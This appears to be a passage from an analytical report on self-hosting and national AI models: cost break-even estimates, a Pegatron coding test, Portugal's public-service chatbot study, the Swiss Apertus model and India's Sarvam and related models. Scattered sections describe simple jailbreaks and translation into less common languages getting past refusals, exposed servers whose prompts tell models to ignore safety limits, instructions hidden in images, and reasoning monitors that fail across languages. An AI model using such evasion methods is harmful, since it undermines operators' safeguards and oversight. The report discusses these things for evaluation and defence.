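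For example, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs two Nvidia A100 chips costing $30,000 together and produces 220 tokens a second. If the company uses the chips for three years, they cost $833 a month. At full power they use about $88 of electricity a month at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The paper leaves out staff costs. If running the machine takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $10,000 a month, that adds $2,500. F is then about $3,420, and almost three-quarters of it is staff.

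The API prices in the example come from the July 2026 list in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, cost $0.30 and $1.20. With one input token for every two output tokens, as in Pan and colleagues' formula, the average price per million tokens is $18.33 for Opus and $0.90 for MiniMax.

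- Compared with Opus, the company breaks even at about 187 million tokens a month.
- Compared with MiniMax, it breaks even at 3.8 billion, more than six times what the machine could produce if it never stopped.

The machine's maximum is 578 million tokens a month, so it has to run at full speed for about a third of the month to match the price of Opus. The cost per token rises quickly if it runs less.

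| Share of capacity in use | Tokens a month | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 578 million | $6 |
| 50% | 289 million | $12 |
| 24% (full speed, office hours only) | 139 million | $25 |
| 10% | 58 million | $59 |

A company whose staff use the model only in office hours would therefore pay more than the Opus price for a much weaker model. This result depends heavily on throughput. Software that processes many requests together can get far more than 220 tokens a second from similar chips, and doubling the speed would halve every cost in the table. But the electricity figure leaves out some costs because it covers only the chips. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a fuller method that adds maintenance and the data centre's own power use.

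Pan and colleagues reach more favourable results. Assuming the same machine runs at full speed throughout working hours, they calculate that it pays for itself in 3.9 months compared with Claude 4 Opus and 30.9 months compared with GPT-5, at 2025 prices. But that many GPT-5 tokens would cost about $990 a month, much less than the $2,500 for staff in the example, so the machine would never pay for itself if the company included its engineer's pay. They also recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, with a break-even time of 0.3 to 3 months. But those times assume 95 to 127 million tokens a month, and a firm using 10 million would wait around ten times as long.

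Other calculations from 2026 also show that the cost comparison depends on use. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) estimates that hosting the open-weight model Mixtral costs $3.16 per million tokens at five requests a second, less than any of the APIs in its comparison. Below about 1.5 to 2 requests a second, the cheaper APIs cost less than hosting. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) looks at small firms that buy a single consumer graphics card. In one of its comparisons, the card would take about 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens a day, but less than ten months at 30 million.

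*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (October 2026) puts the break-even point for one rented chip at 3.7 billion tokens a month if an API charges $0.60 per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion if it charges $0.15. At 70% utilisation, the chip handled only about 288 million tokens a month. The paper suggests that larger scale might change the decision. Scale helps only if it keeps the chips busier or spreads staff costs over more work, because renting more chips of the same kind adds cost as fast as capacity.

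### A test with a software developer

Peng and colleagues at the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron measured the costs in actual use. One developer worked on the company's software for 28 days with Claude Opus through an API, then for 28 days with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model that ran on Pegatron's own machines.

The Claude bill was $8,785, but would have been $77,059 without caching, a discount for text that the provider has already processed. Coding tools resend most of the same text with each request, so 99.3% of the developer's input qualified. For GLM, Peng and colleagues priced four Nvidia B200 chips at the going rental rate of $4 per chip per hour. Reserving them around the clock would cost $10,752, while paying for only 160 hours on shared chips would cost $2,560. After adding labour and operating costs, they found that self-hosting was 40.1% cheaper than Claude with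 shared chips and 43.8% more expensive with reserved ones. Pegatron therefore saves money only if other teams use the chips the rest of the time.

Self-hosting compares less favourably with using the same model through an API. GLM's API price was $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the developer's GLM use would have cost about $1,280, half as much as the shared chips, even without a caching discount. The main benefit of running GLM in-house was that Pegatron's source code stayed on its own network.

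The developer also had more mistakes to fix. Repairs made up about 75% of the saved code changes in the GLM period, compared with 46% in the Claude period, and the gap remained when Peng and colleagues compared changes of similar size. The longest run of consecutive repairs grew from 18 to 58. The evidence comes from one developer, who apparently knew the hypothesis and wrote the change descriptions that the study counted. The coding tool changed together with the model, and Pegatron had compressed GLM to fit on fewer chips, so the model itself may not have caused all the extra repairs.

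### Small local models and Portugal's public services

Many companies want a local model for something less demanding than software development, such as a chatbot that answers questions from their own documents. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of task at the University of Lisbon in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*. They compared local models with the commercial chatbot on Portugal's gov.pt portal, which helps people use more than 2,300 public services. A large technology company supplies the chatbot to the national digital agency, which was also a partner in the study.

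Branco and colleagues' best system used Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with further training in Portuguese. A search program finds up to three relevant pages from gov.pt and adds them to the question before the model answers. The researchers also compressed the model to run on a machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The evaluation used 146 questions with reference answers, most of them taken from gov.pt pages. Some questions had no answer there, including one about how to get a refund for a tarot reading. Each question also had a longer, more conversational version. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 5 for how closely it matched the reference.

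| System | Direct questions | Conversational questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system therefore did about as well as the commercial one. Its small lead on direct questions is weak evidence that it was better, because the judge was Llama 3.3, the model from which Gervásio 70B was made, and may have scored Gervásio's wording more favourably. The large gain from adding search is more convincing and suggests that a company with well-organised documents may not need a leading model to answer questions about them.

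Branco and colleagues also gave the systems 61 requests that a public chatbot should decline, such as to tell a dirty joke or diagnose depression. The gov.pt chatbot declined all of them and the local system all but one. Gervásio 70B on its own declined only 87%, compared with 92% for the original Llama, a difference of about three requests. The local system did better because it checks whether a question concerns public services before answering. An operator can therefore make up for a model's weak refusals by limiting what the service does, though these requests were not attempts to trick the system. The same check also turned away 6% of the questions the system should have answered.

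There is less evidence that the system is affordable. Branco and colleagues give no prices. They ran two copies of the 70B model on ten Nvidia L40 chips and simulated many people using it at once. With 100 users, half the answers took more than 23 seconds to reach 100 tokens, a short paragraph. With 500 users, half took more than a minute. The 8B model was much faster, but its answers were clearly worse. A company with a few dozen users might accept the 70B model's delays, but a national service would probably need more chips.

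### What the operator has to do

A company that self-hosts a model takes over work that an API provider does for all its customers. Lu and colleagues similarly point out that a government that keeps its model closed has to handle all maintenance and improvement itself. Five duties matter most for safety.

- Patching means repairing the software that runs the model. In February 2026 the makers of Ollama, a popular free program for this purpose, fixed a serious flaw that could leak passwords and other users' conversations. The release notes did not describe it as a security update, so many operators never realised they should install it, according to NewMaxx (2026). Researchers disclosed the flaw publicly in May. An operator has to follow such news and update quickly.
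- Access control covers who may use the model and which documents and programs the model may reach. If a bank connects a model to its loan files, the model must not show an employee a file that she could not open herself.
- Logging lets the company reconstruct what happened after an incident. It also creates a store of confidential prompts that a thief could steal or a court could demand, so the company has to decide how long to keep them.
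- Misuse detection requires someone to examine the logs, because no provider is watching for suspicious use.
- Model replacement includes testing a new version, switching to it and keeping the old one in case it fails. Pegatron used three versions of GLM within four weeks. Each switch can change which requests a model refuses as well as how well it works.

Pegatron already had much of what these duties require, including central logs, automatic alerts, staff on call and a way to reverse a faulty software update. A company without them would need far more than a quarter of an engineer's time, which makes self-hosting harder to justify on cost.

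### Model servers open to the internet

Some owners neglect even basic access control. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes the settings. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research group, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys, found over 293 days of scanning that 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries ran Ollama and answered requests from the public internet. In its report on the study, The Hacker News (2026) put China's share at a little over 30%.

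More than 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", which lets a model run code or operate other software. These hosts pose a more serious risk than those whose models only write text, because a stranger who can instruct the model may be able to reach whatever it is connected to. The figure covers only what hosts advertised, so it does not show how many were connected to anything valuable. The researchers also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits.

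Outsiders can do little about such a server, since no provider can close the account of someone who uses it to send spam. Even finding someone to warn may be hard, because the researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts.

The total greatly overstates the number of permanent servers. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a stable group of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Many hosts probably belong to hobbyists. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecoms networks, which include home internet connections, and the most common models were small enough to run on a gaming computer. A careful company's server would not appear in the scan, so the results cannot show what proportion of companies leave their models exposed.

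But the network a machine is on does not reliably show who owns it. Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the machines, which could belong to businesses, universities or individuals. A home computer may also contain an employee's work files. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate scan, found about 10,600 exposed servers and traced some to software companies that had apparently set them up for customers. Employees may also have installed Ollama themselves on machines that their company's security team does not monitor.

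## Apertus, the Swiss public model

Swiss public research institutions trained Apertus, whereas most of the ministries and companies described so far run models that private companies trained. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal institutes of technology, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it on 2 September 2025. The name is Latin for "open". Anyone may download the weights, and the team also published its code, the scripts that rebuild its training data, and copies of the model saved during training. The licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use, according to Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that is the project's strategic partner.

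### How the team built it

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to *Apertus*, the technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), the team trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The team also wrote about 46,000 training examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with some 60,000 speakers.

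Training ran on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, and used up to 4,096 of its 10,752 Nvidia chips. The 70B model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and about 6 million chip-hours. The team estimates that the chips used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and that repeating the run would take about 90 days.

Apertus still depends on foreign companies in some ways. The team used Nvidia's chips and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) adapted from one of Mistral's. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models generated many of the sample answers for the later stages of training.

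### Copyright, personal data and memorised text

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so a later objection doesn't remove pages already collected. The Apertus team instead applied the files as they stood in January 2025 to all data collected since 2013 from the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data.

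The method is stricter than usual, but if the team found no robots.txt file on a site, it took that as consent to use the text. Authors also have no say over their articles on other people's websites, because only the site's owner controls the file.

Filtering data by licence reduced quality more. The team dropped collections of instruction-following examples whose licences were unclear or restricted commercial use. In a trial with an unfinished 8B model, this lowered the score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, from 53.8% to 39.1%, though a few other scores rose slightly.

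To protect personal data, the team searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers. It did not search for names, phone numbers or street addresses, and it skipped mathematical text and code because of false alarms.

The team also changed the training itself, so that the model would be less able to recite what it had read. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The "Goldfish loss" leaves out some of the tokens:

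L = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for about one token in 50, which the model never learns to predict, and 1 for the others. |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. Whether a token is skipped is calculated from the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are skipped each time the model meets the same passage. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and its output soon diverges from the original.

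To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and asked the finished models to continue them. The continuations were no closer to the originals than when the models continued books they had never seen. But the models could largely recite 22 of the 10,672 planted passages. These came from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which appear across the web with different line breaks. A single extra line break changes the calculation and moves the gap, so a model can learn from one copy the words that fall in the gap in another. Models could presumably memorise a widely reprinted news story or song lyric in the same way.

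The method also does little to prevent memorization of short facts. A 500-token passage contains about ten gaps, but a ten-token street address has roughly an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing none. The team tested recitation of long passages, so the results are good evidence about copyright but weak evidence about privacy.

### Whose values the model learned

For most subjects, the team used an existing scoring model, built on Llama, that gives high scores to correct, helpful and harmless answers. Apertus learned many of its refusals this way. For questions without a neutral answer, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, based on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for different languages. Under one article, the model must keep humans in control and avoid any form of self-preservation or power-seeking.

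The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed. This is weaker support than it seems because few people would object to "preventing harm" in the abstract. The survey did not ask residents to judge the model's answers or to choose between two principles in a particular case.

Training on the Charter worked in four steps:

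1. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, sorted a large set of prompts and labelled those that were ideologically controversial. With prompts from two other collections, this gave 72,698.
2. Several Llama and Qwen models answered each controversial prompt, and an early version of Apertus wrote ten answers of its own.
3. Qwen3-32B read the Charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9.
4. The team trained Apertus to favour answers that ranked high compared with its own ten.

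A Chinese model, Qwen, therefore scored how well each answer fitted Swiss values. If Qwen has a slant on a subject such as Taiwan, its scores could pass the slant on to Apertus. The team tested Qwen's scoring on answers they had deliberately made worse. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it is politically neutral. Because the Charter, the scoring instructions and the code are public, a critic could repeat the scoring with another model and compare the results.

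### Capability and safety results

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with other open models. The table shows some of the results for the 70B version. OLMo 2 is an American model that is also fully open, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 come with weights but no training data. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
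|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| MMLU in 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| HarmBench, all requests | 31.9 | 22.5 | 38.8 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench, direct requests only | 10.3 | 9.7 | 24.7 | 13.1 |

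Apertus was clearly weaker than Llama and Qwen models from the previous year, even in its knowledge of Switzerland. The Decoder, a technology news site, reached a similar verdict at launch. But Apertus did better than Llama at translating between German and all six written forms of Romansh. The 70B version outperformed the 8B version by less than its size would suggest. The team suspects that it adjusted the larger model's weights too cautiously during training, and says a tight schedule left no time to find a better setting.

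In safety tests, Apertus refused most plainly worded harmful requests but complied with 36% of harmful requests that used simple jailbreaks. EuroLLM 22B, another fully open multilingual model, complied with 8.5%. In a separate test, Apertus' scores varied little across 12 languages, though these are a tiny fraction of the languages in its training data. Consistency across languages matters because translating a harmful request into a less common language often gets past other models' refusals.

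The team decided not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks, reasoning that people who obtain the model can remove its refusals and that operators have to add their own filters anyway. It tried instead to keep harmful material out of the training data by removing the 5% of web documents in each of nine languages that a classifier rated most toxic. The classifier was designed to detect prejudice, violence and abuse, but not knowledge that helps someone build a weapon. The team also tested the models by hand for dangerous uses, including weapons and medical disinformation, and found nothing it thought justified delaying the release.

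The team's argument holds for determined attackers, but many people who misuse a model will not retrain it. Stronger refusals would stop some of them, particularly where an operator has added no filter. The technical report warns operators to deploy Apertus only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

### Version 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it accepts images and audio as well as text, and follows instructions and uses tools better than the first version. Liip, a Swiss software company that runs Apertus in the public chatbot ZüriCityGPT, says the model can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and has an optional "thinking mode" for harder questions.

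The team had blamed the first version's weak mathematics and programming partly on the lack of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The Swiss AI Initiative, the three institutions' joint programme, published model files for Apertus 1.5 that include versions trained this way. CSCS' announcement gives no test scores, so it does not show how much 1.5 has improved in these areas. In the announcement, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

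The HarmBench results in the table apply only to the first version. A model that reads images and uses tools needs new tests, because an attacker can hide instructions in a picture, and the model can take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers.

### A request to delete personal data

Suppose a woman in Bern discovers that Apertus gives out her name and street address. The team's searches would have missed both. She sends a request to the contact address in the Swiss National AI Institute's (2026) summary of the training data. The team can remove the page containing her details from the data, or ask the dataset's owner to do so, but this helps only with future models. The team cannot simply delete her address from the existing weights, because a model does not store facts as separate entries. Training a new model without the page would take months, and existing copies of the old model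 would still work.

The terms of use therefore describe an output filter, a program that removes personal data from the model's answers before the user sees them. In the terms, as quoted in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the developers promise to "regularly provide a file with hash values". Hashes are short codes like the checksums for Gemini's updates. An operator can use them to recognise the woman's address in an answer without receiving a readable list of everyone who asked for deletion.

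The model card, reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, "strongly" advises users to download and apply the output filter every six months, but does not require it. In late July 2026, almost 11 months after the first release, the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, still said "Currently no output filter is provided," so operators who followed the advice had nothing to download. Perhaps nobody had made a request that called for a filter.

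Even a finished filter would protect the woman only where an operator installed it. An operator who followed the advice but updated the day before the team added her address could still give it out for another six months. Hashes normally match only identical text, so a filter for "Bahnhofstrasse 5" might miss "Bahnhofstr. 5". The Goldfish loss has a similar weakness, since a stray line break can defeat it.

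The team also does not know where all the copies are. People who download the weights from the official page give their contact details and accept the terms, but they may pass the model on. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the next recipient has to comply only with the Apache licence, not with the terms of use. Modified copies spread too, such as Hugging Face's *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion that runs on common software. Its publisher chose to ask users to accept the original conditions, but another publisher might not.

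Under the terms, each user is an "independent controller" of personal data, with its own duties under data protection law. The woman may have to write to every operator separately, and she has no way of finding them all.

A model can still be corrected centrally where many people use one hosted copy. Public AI announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that its online service was running version 1.5, and CSCS is launching a service for Swiss academics. Either organization could apply a filter for all its users at once, much as Anthropic repaired Fable 5.

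### Who uses it and who pays

The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned version of Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model locally to prepare local political news and to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament for politicians who contradict themselves. EPFL researchers have used it as one of the bases for medical models. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Lavrovsky, who speaks for the project, counts at least 70 deployments outside the team and more than a hundred modified versions. One of the modified versions comes from Singapore's SEA-LION project.

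These uses are the team's best reply to people who were disappointed that Apertus wasn't a Swiss ChatGPT. Lavrovsky says the aim was a foundation model, one that others adapt for their own purposes. Translation and document search suit such a model, and Ticino may reasonably care more about confidentiality than about competition mathematics. The reply is less convincing to an operator who wants the strongest model it can host, since Llama and Qwen can also be fine-tuned and were stronger to begin with. Apertus' advantage over them is that its users can find out what went into it.

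Swiss taxpayers seem to pay for most of the upkeep. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge a grant of computing time on CSCS's supercomputer, and researchers at the three institutions do much of the work. Renting chips for the main training run would have cost about $24 million at $4 per chip-hour, the rate Pegatron's researchers assumed for a newer Nvidia chip. That estimate excludes failed runs and salaries.

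The team promises regular updates, and Swissinfo reports that version 2.0 should follow in 2027. But someone who downloads Apertus has no contract that guarantees fixes. If the institutions stopped work, others could legally continue from the published code and data, though few have a supercomputer.

### What full openness adds to oversight

When the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about hidden changes to Claude, the Pentagon could only test the model's answers. A ministry considering Apertus can also examine how the team trained it. It can check whether a particular website was in the data, see what instructions the judge received, and compare saved versions to find when a fault appeared. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses models component by component, found the training code and datasets well documented.

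Openness also lets buyers see choices they might dislike. The team put a small number of "poisoned" examples into the training data to study how they affect a model. It published these examples along with the planted book passages, so outside researchers know exactly what the team added and can run their own tests. A closed provider could add such examples without its customers knowing.

But the published material is hard to check. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, and the only way to prove fully that the published data produced the published weights would be to repeat the training. Even the short documents have gaps. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave a C for transparency to the training data summary that the team wrote for EU purposes. The summary got full marks for describing public datasets but almost none for describing web crawling,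 because the team wrote that it had used crawlers but not how.

Outsiders can also see how the team's claims have changed. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. By November it had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale" and claimed only "a range of innovative techniques" to respect opt-outs, remove personal data and prevent memorisation. The new wording is easier to defend, given the recited passages and the missing filter.

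All of this helps outsiders oversee the developer but, as with other self-hosted models, doesn't show them what operators do with the model. Apache 2.0 also lets an operator keep a modified version secret. The team has set up a public page for reporting dangerous answers, but reporting is voluntary, and a user who wanted a dangerous answer won't report it.

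## India's national language models

The Apertus team wrote its own training examples to teach the model Romansh. India faces a similar task on a far larger scale. Its constitution lists 22 languages, several with tens of millions of speakers, but the web has much less text in them than in English, so global models have less to learn from. The Indian government is supporting developers who promise models that handle these languages better.

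The support comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), according to the technology news site CIOL. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists 12 companies and research groups that the mission has selected.

### The models and their intended uses

Sarvam AI, a start-up founded in 2023, presented two language models at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and later published their weights. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2 at the same summit. On 26 November the government launched Chariot-1, which consists of a language model and a text-to-speech model.

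| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | 22 Indian languages, English | Apache 2.0 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 22 Indian languages, English | Apache 2.0 |
| Param2 | 17 billion | about 2.4 billion | 22 Indian languages | Not given in launch reports |
| Chariot-1 | Not given in launch report | Not given in launch report | Speech in 10 Indian languages and English | Not given in launch report |

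The Sarvam models and Param2 have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. This makes them cheap to run, which matters for a service that hundreds of millions of people might use.

According to Forbes India, Sarvam already provides multilingual voice services and fraud detection for Aadhaar, the national identity system, and is working with the states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu on AI data centres. Business Standard (2026) reported that BharatGen intends Param2 for government, education, health care and farming. Sarvam's founders give language and independence as motives. Financial Express quoted one of them, Vivek Raghavan, as saying that "sovereignty matters much more in AI than building the biggest models".

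### Why Indian languages cost more to process

A tokenizer designed mainly for English often keeps an English word whole but breaks a Hindi or Odia word into many tokens. Developers measure this as "fertility", the average number of tokens per word. High fertility makes a model slower and more expensive to run in that language, and fewer words fit into its context window.

Chariot's developers tackled the problem with a shared alphabet for Indian scripts. Its 350 letters represent 1,012 characters from 12 scripts, so that the model can recognise similar words across languages. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which relays a ministry statement, reports that Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer. At the same price per token, the same text would cost as little as 40% as much. The ministry also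 claims that the method improves performance in Indian languages by 5 to 8% with the same computing power.

This is a good reason to train a model from scratch. A model learns its tokens during training, so a developer who adapts a foreign model can't simply swap in a better tokenizer.

### Whether the answers are better

Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into the 22 languages, in both their own scripts and Latin letters, and tested its models on them. Google's Gemini 3 compared each answer with one from a competing model on fluency, language and script, usefulness, and length. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the larger model won 90% of the comparisons on average and the smaller one 89%. Sarvam designed and ran the test itself, and a wrong answer could still score well on two of the four criteria if it was fluent and in the right language and script.

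Independent tests give less favourable results. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,471 questions about Indian history, law, culture and other subjects, based on schoolbooks and exam guides and translated into 19 languages. The models had to answer from memory. The table compares Sarvam 30B with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Sarvam's averages for the Indian languages are calculated from the paper's scores by subject.

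| Language | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam 30B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.2% | 48.7% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 38.6% |
| Marathi | 60.7% | 35.0% |
| Gujarati | 58.1% | 40.7% |

Gemma therefore did better than the Indian model on knowledge of India, and its lead was larger in all three Indian languages than in English. The paper also reports a lead in Bengali, Tamil and four other languages, but those figures are less reliable. The gaps between Gemma's scores in these six languages are almost the same in all nine subjects, a pattern that separate tests would be unlikely to produce.

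Gemini generated the questions and a Gemma model judged the answers, which could favour Google's models. But such a bias cannot easily explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini also beat Sarvam in English, by 11 points, and simple text matching gave almost the same ranking as the judge.

Two other studies tested the larger Sarvam model on different skills:

- *VakyArth* looks at whether models understand what a speaker implies in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. *VakyArth* (2026) found Gemma 4 31B the most reliable. Sarvam 105B got 77% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 86% for Gemma, and was also weaker at translation.
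- *IndicDBBench* asks models to turn a question into a database query. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), Sarvam 105B succeeded in 20% of tasks in English and an average of 13% in five Indian languages. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 54% to 48%, so Sarvam lost a much larger share of its ability when the language changed.

The Sarvam models also tend to guess. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that both gave many false answers to factual questions instead of declining to answer. That is a serious weakness in a model that tells citizens which benefits they can claim.

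Sarvam's best defence is that none of these tests covers speech, which its founders consider essential for reaching people who seldom type. Its smaller model also needs little computing power per token. A public service would normally give the model official documents to search. Doing so greatly improved a weaker model's answers in the Portuguese study, but it does not correct a model's poor understanding of the question.

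Better evidence will require a common test, because Agarwal and Jain found that Indian developers use different language benchmarks and mostly report their own results. Of the 12 supported developers, only Sarvam publishes scores across several fields. Agarwal works for a Sarvam customer, the authority that runs Aadhaar, though the paper shows Sarvam well behind the leading global models.

The language argument for national models is therefore stronger on cost and speech than on the quality of written answers. A ministry that only wanted the best written answers in Hindi would have good reason to run Gemma on its own machines.

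### Safety tests in Indian languages

Sarvam AI says it trained its models to refuse harmful requests using rules modelled on those of leading developers, examples of general and India-specific risks, and jailbreaks found by an automated system. Its benchmark tables cover knowledge, reasoning and tool use but contain no safety scores. The launch reports on Param2 and Chariot-1 mention no safety tests, and Agarwal and Jain left safety out of their comparison.

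Outsiders have tested Sarvam-M, an older model that the company built on one of Mistral's. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), it resisted 80% of jailbreaks and got full marks for safety across languages. The other four models in the study also got full marks for safety across languages, so that test did not distinguish between them. Every jailbreak score was a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five prompts. Mistral's training may also explain part of Sarvam-M's results, so they are weak evidence about the models Sarvam has since trained from scratch.

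The largest test of refusals in Indian languages covered only foreign models. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, to check whether models refuse too much. Ten models, including Claude, Grok and Llama, produced 60,000 answers, and GPT-4o labelled each as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

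About 19% of the answers were unsafe. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages. For example, the answer to whether Brahmins are superior to other castes was labelled "unsafe" in Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

The 12.8% rate of agreement across all 12 languages sounds worse than it is. If a model's answer gets its usual label with probability p in each language, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 agree is p¹², and p¹² = 0.128 gives p ≈ 0.84. A model could therefore get its usual label 84% of the time in each language and still produce this result. GPT-4o matched human judges only moderately well, so some of the disagreement comes from its labelling mistakes. A refusal in one language and a safe answer in another also count as a disagreement, although neither does harm.

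Even so, a safety test in English is not enough for an Indian service. If refusals fail in 16% of cases in one language, an attacker needs only a few attempts or a translation program. According to Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, an earlier study of ten languages also found that models were much less safe outside English. But the safety of the first version of Apertus varied little across the 12 languages its developers tested, so careful training may reduce the problem.

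Developers sometimes look for misuse or deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that this also works less well across a range of languages. A state government that runs the downloaded weights needs its own filters, and a filter that recognises a dangerous request in Hindi may miss the same request in Santali.

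### What stays foreign

Sarvam trained both models in India, in a data centre run by the Indian company Yotta, but on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also gave technical support, and Sarvam used Nvidia's software to compress the larger model's weights. Sarvam's investors include the American venture capital funds Lightspeed and Khosla. Its test of Indian languages also relied on American models, with Claude writing the reference answers and Gemini judging the results.

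These dependencies carry different risks. If Nvidia stopped supplying India, the Sarvam models would keep running on existing chips and Indian users could still download the weights from AIKosh, a government site, but training a successor would become much harder. The foreign models used in testing are easier to replace, but they can pass on their own biases about what makes a good answer.

Other supported developers depend more directly on foreign work. Tech Mahindra built a Hindi model for schools with Nvidia's NeMo, the toolkit whose licence fees critics compared with oil royalties. Avataar AI based its video model on one by Alibaba. Agarwal and Jain propose three classes: models trained from scratch on Indian-controlled computers with a significant share of Indian data, Indian-led models with some foreign components, and adapted foreign models. Sarvam's two models are in the first class,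 and Param2 is provisionally included because the public evidence is incomplete.

### South Korea's contest

The same question arose in South Korea, where the science ministry is funding rival teams to build a national model from scratch. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the internet company Naver because its entry reused the part of Alibaba's Qwen that processes images. Naver replied that it had developed the core of the model itself. In Agarwal and Jain's scheme, the entry would probably belong in the second class.

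The ministry's strict rule makes sense if the aim is to teach Korean engineers every step of building a model, or to avoid hidden faults in foreign weights. It does less for continuity, because a component a company has already downloaded keeps working whatever Alibaba does. The rule also does not cover the chips used for training. A group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained the 519 billion weights of its entry, A.X K1, from scratch, but used up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips to do it.

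### How common foreign dependence is

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has counted such projects worldwide since 2023. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), first published in April 2026, covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China. By the August update, it included 184 projects in 67 countries, and India had the most, with 11.

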